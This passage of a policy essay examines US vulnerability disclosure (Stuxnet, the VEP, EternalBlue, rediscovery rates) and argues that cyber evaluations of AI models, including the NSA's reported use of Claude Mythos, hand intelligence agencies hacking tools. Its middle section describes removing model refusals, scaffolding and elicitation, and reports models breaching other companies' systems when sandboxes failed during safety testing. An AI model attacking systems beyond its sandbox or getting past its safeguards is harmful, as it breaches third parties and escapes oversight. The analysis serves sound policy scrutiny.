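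The secrecy also wasted defenders' time. DHS staff spent a year analysing the worm, and if other parts of the US government made it, those staff were working out what their colleagues already knew. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm*, private experts complained that the department's bulletins came late or lacked key data. Sean McGurk, who ran the DHS programme that had sponsored the Siemens test, disputed this, saying his team had begun analysing the worm immediately.

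Siemens had invited the testers in, and was then accused of helping to sabotage a customer. Reuters' *Iran accuses Siemens over Stuxnet virus attack* (2011) quoted an Iranian commander, Gholamreza Jalali, as saying Iran should hold the company responsible. Other vendors could see that they might face the same accusation even if no tester had leaked anything, because the laboratory's classified work prevented it from giving a full denial.

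It is less clear that companies withdrew. The Los Angeles Times reported that the laboratory's experts responded to 116 requests for help in 2010 and 342 in roughly the first nine months of 2011. Fear of Stuxnet may have led more companies to seek help than suspicion deterred. The figures cover only requests for help, though, and a company could ask for help after an attack but still refuse to submit its next product for testing.

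### Delay without a war

Defenders of the operation argue that it delayed an Iranian bomb without a war. Broad and colleagues reported that Israel had asked President Bush for bunker-busting bombs and other equipment for an air attack, but the White House refused. Israel expected such an attack to set Iran back about three years. Dagan's estimate of 2015 for an Iranian bomb suggested that Israel believed it had gained at least as much time without a strike. Assante, who had warned about imitation, still told reporters that the benefit of slowing a nuclear weapons programme might "absolutely outweigh the risk".

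According to Zetter, the planners wanted to slow enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. Iran did accept limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018, and Natanz has since been bombed. Sabotage achieved a great deal if it helped postpone that bombing by more than a decade. But if Lindsay is right about how little it disrupted enrichment, sanctions and diplomacy deserve most of the credit for the delay. Uncertainty about what Stuxnet achieved also weakens proposals to sabotage rival AI projects in the same way.

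Even someone who accepts the whole case for the sabotage can object to using a defensive test for it. The planners could buy Siemens equipment on the open market and study it in their own laboratory for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build a mock centrifuge plant. Using the Idaho findings would have saved them little, and it would have put at risk the cooperation that American power and water companies relied on to get their own systems fixed.

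## How the US government decides whether to disclose or keep a software flaw

Since 2010 the US government has used the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP) to decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying or attacks. "Equities" means the interests that agencies have in a flaw, such as protecting hospitals or spying on a foreign army.

The government kept its review process secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and used it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, denied this. It also revealed the review process, which it said favoured disclosure unless there was a clear security or law enforcement need for secrecy.

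No public evidence contradicts the denial, but the process had not been working as ODNI's statement implied. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, says only the NSA reviewed flaws in the early years, and it did so internally. The White House said in 2014 that it had "reinvigorated" the policy. The digital-rights group EFF sued for the documents, and none it received appeared to be newer than 2010.

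### The steps

In November 2017, the Trump administration published the charter that sets the current rules. It was under pressure because the government had lost control of classified hacking tools that others then used in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017). The charter covers flaws in commercial, open-source and government-made products, including industrial control systems. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known.

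1. The agency that has the flaw notifies the Executive Secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
4. If an agency objects, experts from both sides meet within seven business days to look for a consensus.
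5. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and decides by majority vote when its members can't agree.
6. An agency that loses can contest the decision, which then moves up through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public or harmless in some other way.

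The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn only selected organisations, or tell the maker by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are already exploiting a flaw it has kept, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

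The board has members from ten departments and agencies: Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, ODNI, Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce (which includes the government's AI testing centre) and the White House budget office. The White House cybersecurity coordinator directs the process. Rob Joyce, who held that post when the charter came out, had led the NSA's hacking group.

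The board considers four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria are how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely an opponent is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The intelligence and operational criteria are what agencies could use the flaw for and whether they have another way to get the same result. The last two groups cover how the government's relations with companies and with other countries would change if they learned that it had known about the flaw.

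The default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. But the charter does not weight the criteria, and some of the questions are very hard to answer. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk of many flaws, because other companies build its code into medical devices, banking machines and infrastructure without its knowledge.

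The NSA has more influence than its share of the votes suggests, because it looks for flaws and also runs the secretariat that circulates them. The 2010 policy gave the secretariat to the agency's defensive arm and required it to stay neutral, but the NSA has since merged that arm with its hackers.

### What the process leaves out

Flaws covered by agreements with partners or tied to sensitive operations never reach a vote, because the charter exempts them. The details are in a classified annex. According to Zero Day, the partner exemption covers flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must report exempt flaws to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many each agency has.

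The exemption for purchases is hard to defend on security grounds. Zero Day explains that sellers ask for non-disclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The flaws that others are most likely to have can therefore be exempt from the review in which officials are supposed to consider whether anyone else has them.

The charter's definition of a flaw also excludes some weaknesses, such as poor configuration and products designed without security features. The controllers at Natanz accepted programs from anyone who could reach them, so the board might not have counted this as a flaw.

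The exemption for research matters most for AI safety work. It comes from the 2010 policy, which the government released in redacted form as *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015). Flaws found in "federally-sponsored open and unclassified research" don't have to go through the process, whether the researchers work at an agency, a national laboratory or a contractor. The researchers must still notify the Executive Secretariat, which notifies all participating agencies "for purposes of general USG awareness".

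The 2017 charter replaced the earlier policy. It has its own exemption for flaws that are found through security research or incident response and that the finders intend to disclose quickly. The earlier policy is still the clearest public guide to what the intelligence agencies are told about such flaws.

Suppose researchers at the government's AI testing centre run an open, unclassified study in which a model finds a new flaw in a real product. Under the 2010 rule, they could tell the maker without waiting for a vote, but the NSA and other participating agencies would also receive notice of the flaw, perhaps before a patch existed. Nothing in the unredacted text limits how much detail the notice contains or stops the recipients from using the flaw before it is patched. The agencies would have days or weeks to use it, or longer against targets that are slow to install patches.

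A classified test would fall outside the research exemption, so a flaw the testers found would go through the full process. Until that process ended, the policy would bar them from telling anyone outside the government. Secrecy around AI tests could thus change the default from immediate disclosure to a decision by a board on which intelligence agencies have votes.

A confidentiality agreement might also let a US agency keep a flaw without any review. This could happen if Britain's AI Security Institute or an AI company told the agency about a flaw on condition that it stay secret. The institute or company could prevent this by reporting the flaw directly to the product's maker.

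The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers only flaws in products. It does not cover methods for getting a model to write exploits, or copies of a model without its safeguards, and the US government has published no equivalent procedure for deciding whether agencies may use those for attack.

### The published figures

The best-known figure comes from the NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015). The agency stated that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the NSA had kept the others for national security reasons.

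The NSA didn't say how many flaws it reviewed, how serious the ones it kept were, or when it disclosed the rest. Menn, writing for Reuters a week later, quoted current and former officials who said the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before telling the makers. A former White House official thought it reasonable to assume this was true of much of the 91% it disclosed. An agency could count a flaw as disclosed even if it had used the flaw to spy for several years before reporting it.

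The first public count came a decade later. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered, so the government had first decided to keep about a quarter of the flaws it disclosed that year.

ODNI didn't say how many flaws the government reviewed or how many it kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from the 39 disclosed flaws. It also didn't say how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The law requires an unclassified count for every year since 2018, but the 2023 figure was the only one ODNI had made public when Zero Day reported on it in early 2025. Congress's intelligence committees receive a fuller classified report, which must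 include the number of flaws exempted from review. Senator Ron Wyden published the 2023 count, and one of his aides complained that the public can't tell how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, is the best-known example of the harm that keeping a flaw secret can cause. It attacked the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could send malformed messages that corrupted the computer's memory and made it run the attacker's code. The attack required no password or mistake by the user, so malware that used it could spread between computers by itself.

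The Washington Post reported in May 2017, citing unnamed former officials, that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years. One of them called the intelligence it brought in "unreal". The Post also reported that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. It isn't publicly known whether the Equities Review Board ever considered the flaw. If the Post's dates are right, the NSA began using the exploit when, by Daniel's account, no other agency was taking part in the reviews.

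In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, wrote that the leak gave the impression of "an NSA that's out of control" (quoted in Hackett, 2016). The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised what the thieves had, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. How the group got the tools has never become public.

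On 12 May WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, began using EternalBlue to spread. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, estimated that hospitals and doctors cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom both governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. Flashpoint (2017) notes that both attacks spread through a Windows flaw, though NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to reach patched ones. It spread well beyond Ukraine, and its victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated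 the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Earlier disclosure would have reduced the harm but not prevented all of it. Microsoft's patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, and the worm still infected hundreds of thousands of computers that lacked it. With five more years, many owners would have replaced or updated those machines. The thieves would also have had a much less valuable exploit to publish. But keeping the flaw secret let the NSA collect intelligence over those years, which may have been very important, though the public cannot check.

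A target can also learn from an attack without stealing anything from the NSA. In Menn's article, Denelle Dixon-Thayer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned that the victim of a US attack could detect the technique and reuse it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had probably done this. The group was using versions of related NSA tools by March 2016, months before the first Shadow Brokers leak, and may have built them by studying an NSA attack.

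By the NSA's way of counting, the flaw behind EternalBlue could go down as disclosed, since the agency did eventually tell Microsoft.

### How likely is someone else to find the flaw?

The argument for keeping a flaw depends heavily on rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds it while the agency keeps it secret. Suppose that chance is r in any one year. The chance that nobody finds the flaw in a year is then 1 − r, and the chance that nobody finds it in t years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. So the chance that someone else has found it after t years is:

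1 − (1 − r)^t

Two studies from 2017 gave very different values for r. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It estimated that, after a year, others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to its maker. They first estimated the yearly rate at 15% to 20% (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, 2017). They later lowered it to 12.7% because some of the duplicates they had counted came from Google's automated testing software or from the same person reporting twice.

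| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Chance that someone else has found the flaw after five years |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private exploit collection | 5.7% | 25% |
| Chrome browser | 10.8% | 44% |
| Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL together, revised | 12.7% | 49% |
| The same four products, original estimate | 15–20% | 56–67% |
| Android phones | 21.9% | 71% |

Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaws in each study. The private group chose flaws it could turn into working exploits, and such flaws are probably harder to find than average. Herr and colleagues looked at more than 2,600 flaws rated serious, but not all of them were useful to an attacker. Finders often use similar tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes, so they tend to find the same flaws. The RAND sample is closer to what an intelligence agency would keep, but it has usable dates for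 only about 127 flaws, and outsiders can't inspect it.

The studies also measured different events. RAND's 5.7% is the rate at which secret flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy care more about rediscovery by foreign spies, who wouldn't announce what they found. That would make 5.7% too low. But many of the people who publish flaws are researchers who want them fixed, and their discoveries end the agency's advantage without helping an enemy. The second study also misses secret finds, and it stops counting when a patch comes out because people have little reason to report a flaw after that.

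The formula's weakness is that it assumes the same risk of rediscovery every year. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly because patches ended the count, but probably also because easy flaws are found quickly, leaving the hard ones. RAND's data also suggest that the risk falls over time. At 5.7% a year, the formula predicts that others would have found 56% of the flaws after 14 years, but CyberScoop gives RAND's actual figure as 40%. An agency that has kept a flaw for five years with no sign that anyone else has found it may have some reason to think it is hard to find.

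Neither study shows how many of the flaws the NSA keeps secret have also been found by other people. The original version of *Taking Stock* suggested that rediscovery of secret US flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier (2017) withdrew the claim in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had applied their rediscovery rates to an outside estimate that the NSA held 50 to 250 flaws, although nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it keeps. The Shadow Brokers leak provides some direct evidence. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the leak, but five flaws are too few to give a reliable rate.

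Even a low rediscovery rate leaves a risk if the flaw affects enough people. RAND researchers found that turning a usable flaw into a working exploit took a median of only 22 days, so a rival who rediscovers one can soon attack with it. The formula also leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue reached criminals and foreign states, so the risk of keeping a flaw is higher than any figure in the table. All these rates predate AI models that find flaws on their own, and *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in flaws found this way requires changes to the VEP.

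## How testing a model for hacking ability gives an agency a hacking tool

A flaw that an agency keeps secret gives it a way into one product, but a model that finds flaws and writes exploits can keep supplying new ways in for as long as the agency can use it. To measure how well a model does this, testers need much of what an attacker would need.

### The steps of a cyber evaluation

A cyber evaluation measures how far a model gets when someone asks it to hack something. Most testers go through five steps.

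Testers start by choosing targets. The simplest are puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a flaw the testers planted. Harder targets include whole simulated networks, such as Zero Energy, and real products with undiscovered flaws. A planted flaw is little use to an attacker because it exists only in the test, unlike a flaw in a real product. Testers can also build a replica of a real network. If the original belongs to a foreign ministry, a successful test is also a rehearsal for breaking into the ministry.

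Next, the testers connect the model to tools. A language model only produces text, so they run it inside a program, often called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. The model might run a scan of the network, read the resulting list of machines and pick one to attack. The computer usually has the same scanners, password crackers and code analysers that professional hackers use, and these work against any address they can reach. Testers try to confine them with a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the outside, but sandboxes can fail. In August, Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Meta had become the third major AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Those test set-ups were able to attack outside systems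 without first being converted into attack software.

The third step is to remove the refusals and filters that come with public models, because they would keep testers from measuring what the model can do. A developer can switch off the filters for chosen accounts or supply a version that it never trained to refuse. Testers who have a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can retrain it to comply, usually at little cost. A model changed in this way will attack a real network just as it would a practice one.

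Testers then improve the elicitation by rewriting prompts, allowing more tokens, having the model keep notes, or running several copies that divide up the work. They also read the logs of failed attempts and adjust the set-up. Most of these improvements would help in a real attack, because they deal with the model's weaknesses, such as losing track of a long task or stopping too early.

Finally, the testers score the results. Some tests only check whether the model found the right flag, and that check has no use outside the test. Others use a program that runs the model's exploit against a fresh copy of the target and checks whether it gained control, for instance whether it could read a protected file. An attacker could have a model write hundreds of exploits and use the same program to pick out the ones that work. A developer could also train the model on the program's results, which would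 make it better at writing exploits.

A modest score can still be good enough for an attacker, who needs only one success. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts don't affect each other, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%. The odds would be worse on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. An attacker with a good replica of the network can practice on it without alerting them, then use only the successful method on the live network.

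### What the tester has at the end

After a thorough evaluation, the tester has a model that complies with hacking requests, a scaffold adapted to that model and, in some tests, a program that checks whether exploits work. The tester also has the logs, and the log of a successful run lists every command in order. That log is close to a plan for repeating the attack and may contain working exploits.

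Ordinary customers get a model that refuses much of this work, and sometimes they get a weaker model. Fable 5, which Anthropic released widely in June 2026, is a limited version of its more tightly held Mythos model, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

Test software doesn't cover everything that a real operation requires. Attackers must also hide where the attack comes from, avoid the target's monitoring and know which files are worth stealing. A criminal gang may struggle with these tasks, but they are routine work for the NSA's hackers. The agency can therefore use test software more easily than most others who have it, though it also needs it less.

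### Claude Mythos and the NSA

Before Anthropic announced Mythos, it had fallen out with the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA. Axios' *Scoop* explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Neither condition concerned breaking into foreign networks. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off and labelled it a "supply chain risk".

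When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access to only about 40 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. ProPublica describes the goal as finding and fixing flaws before criminals and hostile governments could exploit them with similar tools. Anthropic named only 12 of the organisations. Later that month, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one said the agency was among the unnamed organisations. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model.

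Bloomberg soon reported part of the answer, again citing unnamed officials. According to eWeek's summary of that report, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the NSA was looking for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing Mythos with its other tools, and the model's speed had impressed the agency. The officials didn't say which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. The US government and many foreign governments use Microsoft products, so the same search could help the agency defend US systems or spy on foreign ones.

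CISA, which has no offensive mission, didn't have Mythos at that stage. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had it. The article also quoted Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, whose job is to bring AI into both offensive and defensive operations. He said military rules already dealt with the danger to hospitals and schools "if we train a model to go hack an entire country", and he ruled out letting such a tool operate without human oversight. Novotny was speaking for Cyber Command, not the NSA, and he didn't say that it had used Mythos.

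The most direct claim about offensive use came in early June, when the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in offensive operations. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, says half a dozen engineers were embedded in the agency. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, adds that they were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications.

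Accounts of the report differ on how far the work had gone. Semafor wrote that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for hacking. Curry, whose more cautious account is safer to rely on, wrote that the agency had begun exploring offensive use and that it was unclear whether any live operation involved the model.

If the Financial Times was right, Anthropic gave the NSA expertise as well as access. Building applications around a model and showing people how to get the best from it is the same work that testers do when they connect tools and improve elicitation, and few people know how a model behaves better than its maker's engineers. Since Anthropic's staff were helping, the NSA would not have been secretly diverting a defensive tool. Curry says the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and only then considered using it for attack. The NSA could thus learn from defensive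 work what the model was good at before deciding whether to use it offensively.

### The test on classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command. When The Economist later quoted the remark, many people online took it to mean the model was far more dangerous than anyone had realised.

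The Economist's defence editor then posted a correction, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was red teaming to test the security of internal networks. On 23 June an official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. The model had found them within hours, but the official didn't say it had exploited them. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that no outsider had broken in.

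The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, so the public evidence consists of a second-hand statement by Senator Warner and the accounts of anonymous officials. Warner and the officials agree that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in classified American networks during an authorised test, but only Warner said that it broke into nearly all of them.

The test is good evidence that the NSA's access to Mythos helped defenders, who can now fix the weaknesses it found. American classified networks are presumably among the best protected in the world, so if a model can find weaknesses in them within hours, the NSA also has reason to expect similar results against other governments' networks. The comparison isn't exact, because red teams often start with information and access that a foreign spy would have to obtain first.

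### Losing access to Mythos 5

The day after Warner spoke, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed but complied by disabling both models for every customer. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the administration to reverse the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good", and that many signatories regularly used other models for security work.

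The order also affected the government's own hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, though one said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who corrected Warner said the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

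The government lifted the restrictions after two weeks without a public explanation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report from August. While access was off, the agency couldn't start new work with Mythos 5, but it would still have had any exploits, logs and methods from earlier work.

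The same report gives the most detailed account of how the NSA was using Mythos by the summer. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the model's potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks. The agency had the model on an "experimental" basis and was using it to check American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

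The officials didn't say whether the model was working on replicas or on the foreign networks themselves. If the NSA used the real networks, the test was already part of an espionage operation; otherwise it was a rehearsal for one. Either way, the agency would be learning how to attack those particular networks, which it couldn't learn from a test on an invented company's network. No official has confirmed on the record that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign system.

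### How testing moved towards the NSA

Meanwhile, the main responsibility for testing models' hacking ability moved from CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, to the NSA. In the spring CAISI had still seemed to be gaining ground. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Together with its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, these covered five leading American developers.

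The intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cites a Washington Post report from May that they were at odds with the Commerce Department over who should do it. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence, though he thought the Commerce Department should also take part.

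In May, President Trump rejected an order on testing hours before he was due to sign it. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

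Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its section on testing works as follows:

1. Officials create a classified benchmark to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides.
3. If the model meets it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
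4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which can include operators of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models, so developers can refuse to hand over a model. They still have to accept the label, and Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the NSA applies it using a test that companies can't see or contest.

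The Commerce Department lost influence under the order, according to the text published by the White House. The order puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) in charge of creating the benchmark and the access programme. Commerce is one of several bodies they must consult. The NSA director decides whether a model passes the threshold, and the order names several officials to consult on that decision, including the head of CISA but nobody from Commerce. After the order, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

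Running this benchmark could help an agency a good deal in its own operations. To set a sensible threshold, its staff need realistic targets and must test each strong model with its refusals removed. They would then know which leading model was best at each part of an attack, which is the comparison a military buyer of hacking tools would want.

Government staff can also have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, so they could search common software for flaws before many of its defenders could do so with the same model. Thirty days is longer than the median time RAND found for people to write an exploit, and recent models need far less time. The order doesn't limit how long the government may take beforehand to decide whether a model is covered.

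The order's "use" requirements might forbid operational use, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework's details.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was going to "take advantage of that". DiMolfetta notes that access could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one to test classified networks. Kosiba didn't name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't establish that the early-access programme was fully running.

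The programme excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves a gap in testing, but the NSA can still download those models and remove their refusals itself. Novotny said Cyber Command was building systems that could run even a Chinese open-source model if its operators wanted one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities, but they work under Pentagon contracts, so their checks would do more to make the results accurate than to keep those results away from military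 hackers.

### The British route

Britain left testing with a civilian body, but its intelligence staff can still use the models. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute (AISI). No public account describes what GCHQ's staff have done with Mythos or any conditions on their use. A developer that lets AISI test a model should therefore ask who else will be able to use it.

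### The case for full-strength testing

Testers have good reason to test a model at full strength, because criminals may get around its refusals, a spy may steal its weights, or a rival may release an equally capable model with no safeguards. An accurate estimate of the risk therefore requires the same steps that are most useful to an attacker. Testers can leave behind less that an attacker could use by choosing invented targets, working on the developer's servers and deleting exploits afterwards, but they can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

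There is also a case for involving the NSA in particular, because its staff know how foreign hackers operate and can test classified networks that most civilian testers are not allowed to enter. Senior NSA officials told the New York Times that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, and the test on classified systems supports their claim.

Other officials defend the offensive use itself. One who had recently left the government said that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". American experts estimate that China is six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced models, and Chinese hackers have already broken into American power, water and communications networks. If China's agencies will soon have such tools, a government might reasonably want its own agencies to learn to use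 them first.

These arguments support different arrangements. The need for full-strength testing doesn't determine who should do it, and CAISI, which has no hackers to pass a model on to, had Mythos in April. The NSA's knowledge of classified networks is a good reason to let its defenders test those networks, but they could do that without deciding which models count as dangerous or getting every model before other defenders. If the government wants a model for attack, it can say so and let the developer accept or refuse. The Pentagon already negotiates with AI companies over military use. A company that hands over a model for a safety test hasn't necessarily agreed to anything more, and under the present secrecy it may be unable to find out whether the NSA's hackers also used the model.

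## What happens to software flaws that AI finds

An attacker who learns of a software flaw can use it until the owners of affected computers install a patch. AI models find flaws much faster than people can check, report and fix them, so many known flaws are now waiting to be fixed. During that wait, an intelligence agency has several chances to learn of a flaw without running the model itself.

### From discovery to an installed patch

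Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to search a widely used program for flaws, and the model finds a possible way to break in. A security agency could have the same finding that day if it ran a similar search or was working with the researcher.

Many such findings are wrong or trivial, so someone has to validate them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Echo ran three models on three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach. The models had rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after checking. The surest way to check a flaw is to write an exploit and test it, so an agency that learns of a flaw after validation may also receive an exploit.

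The researcher then tells the maker, either directly or through a go-between such as VINCE, the platform CISA uses. Staff handling reports there may learn of the flaw before the maker has started work on it. The queue is often long at this stage. Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft told a conference in August that flaws were arriving "at an AI pace" while people still processed them "at a human scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The project behind curl, a data transfer tool, stopped accepting reports for a month.

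More people hear about the flaw while the software's maker writes a patch, and a vague hint may be enough for someone to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found the exploit for an unpatched flaw well before the patch was public, given only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. An agency that watches developers' discussions and draft fixes could do the same.

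Publishing a patch reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. An agency that learned of the flaw only from the patch can still exploit it against users who haven't installed the patch.

### Gold Eagle

The US government now runs a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, in consultation with the NSA director, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity (Federal Register). The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in flaws. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

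Gold Eagle mainly coordinates searches so that participants don't all scan the same software, validates what they find, and helps get patches written and distributed. It passes flaws to software makers through VINCE. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists federal agencies among those who receive validated flaws, along with software makers and the operators of affected systems. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would sort and fix the flaws together, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

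The NSA's part is less clear. Schlangen (2026) names the agency as one of the clearinghouse's partners in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides When the Affected Vendor Is Told?*, but the government hasn't explained which flaws the agency sees, in how much detail, or whether it sees them before the software's maker does. Information about the searches could also be useful to the NSA. If it were keeping a router flaw secret and learned that nobody planned to scan that router, it would have more reason to expect the flaw to remain usable.

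No public rule specifically exempts flaws sent to Gold Eagle from the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), and most of them fit the VEP charter's definition of a flaw that needs review. But the charter's exemption for researchers who intend to disclose quickly might apply. Its exemption for agreements with partners might also apply if a company shares a flaw with Gold Eagle on confidential terms.

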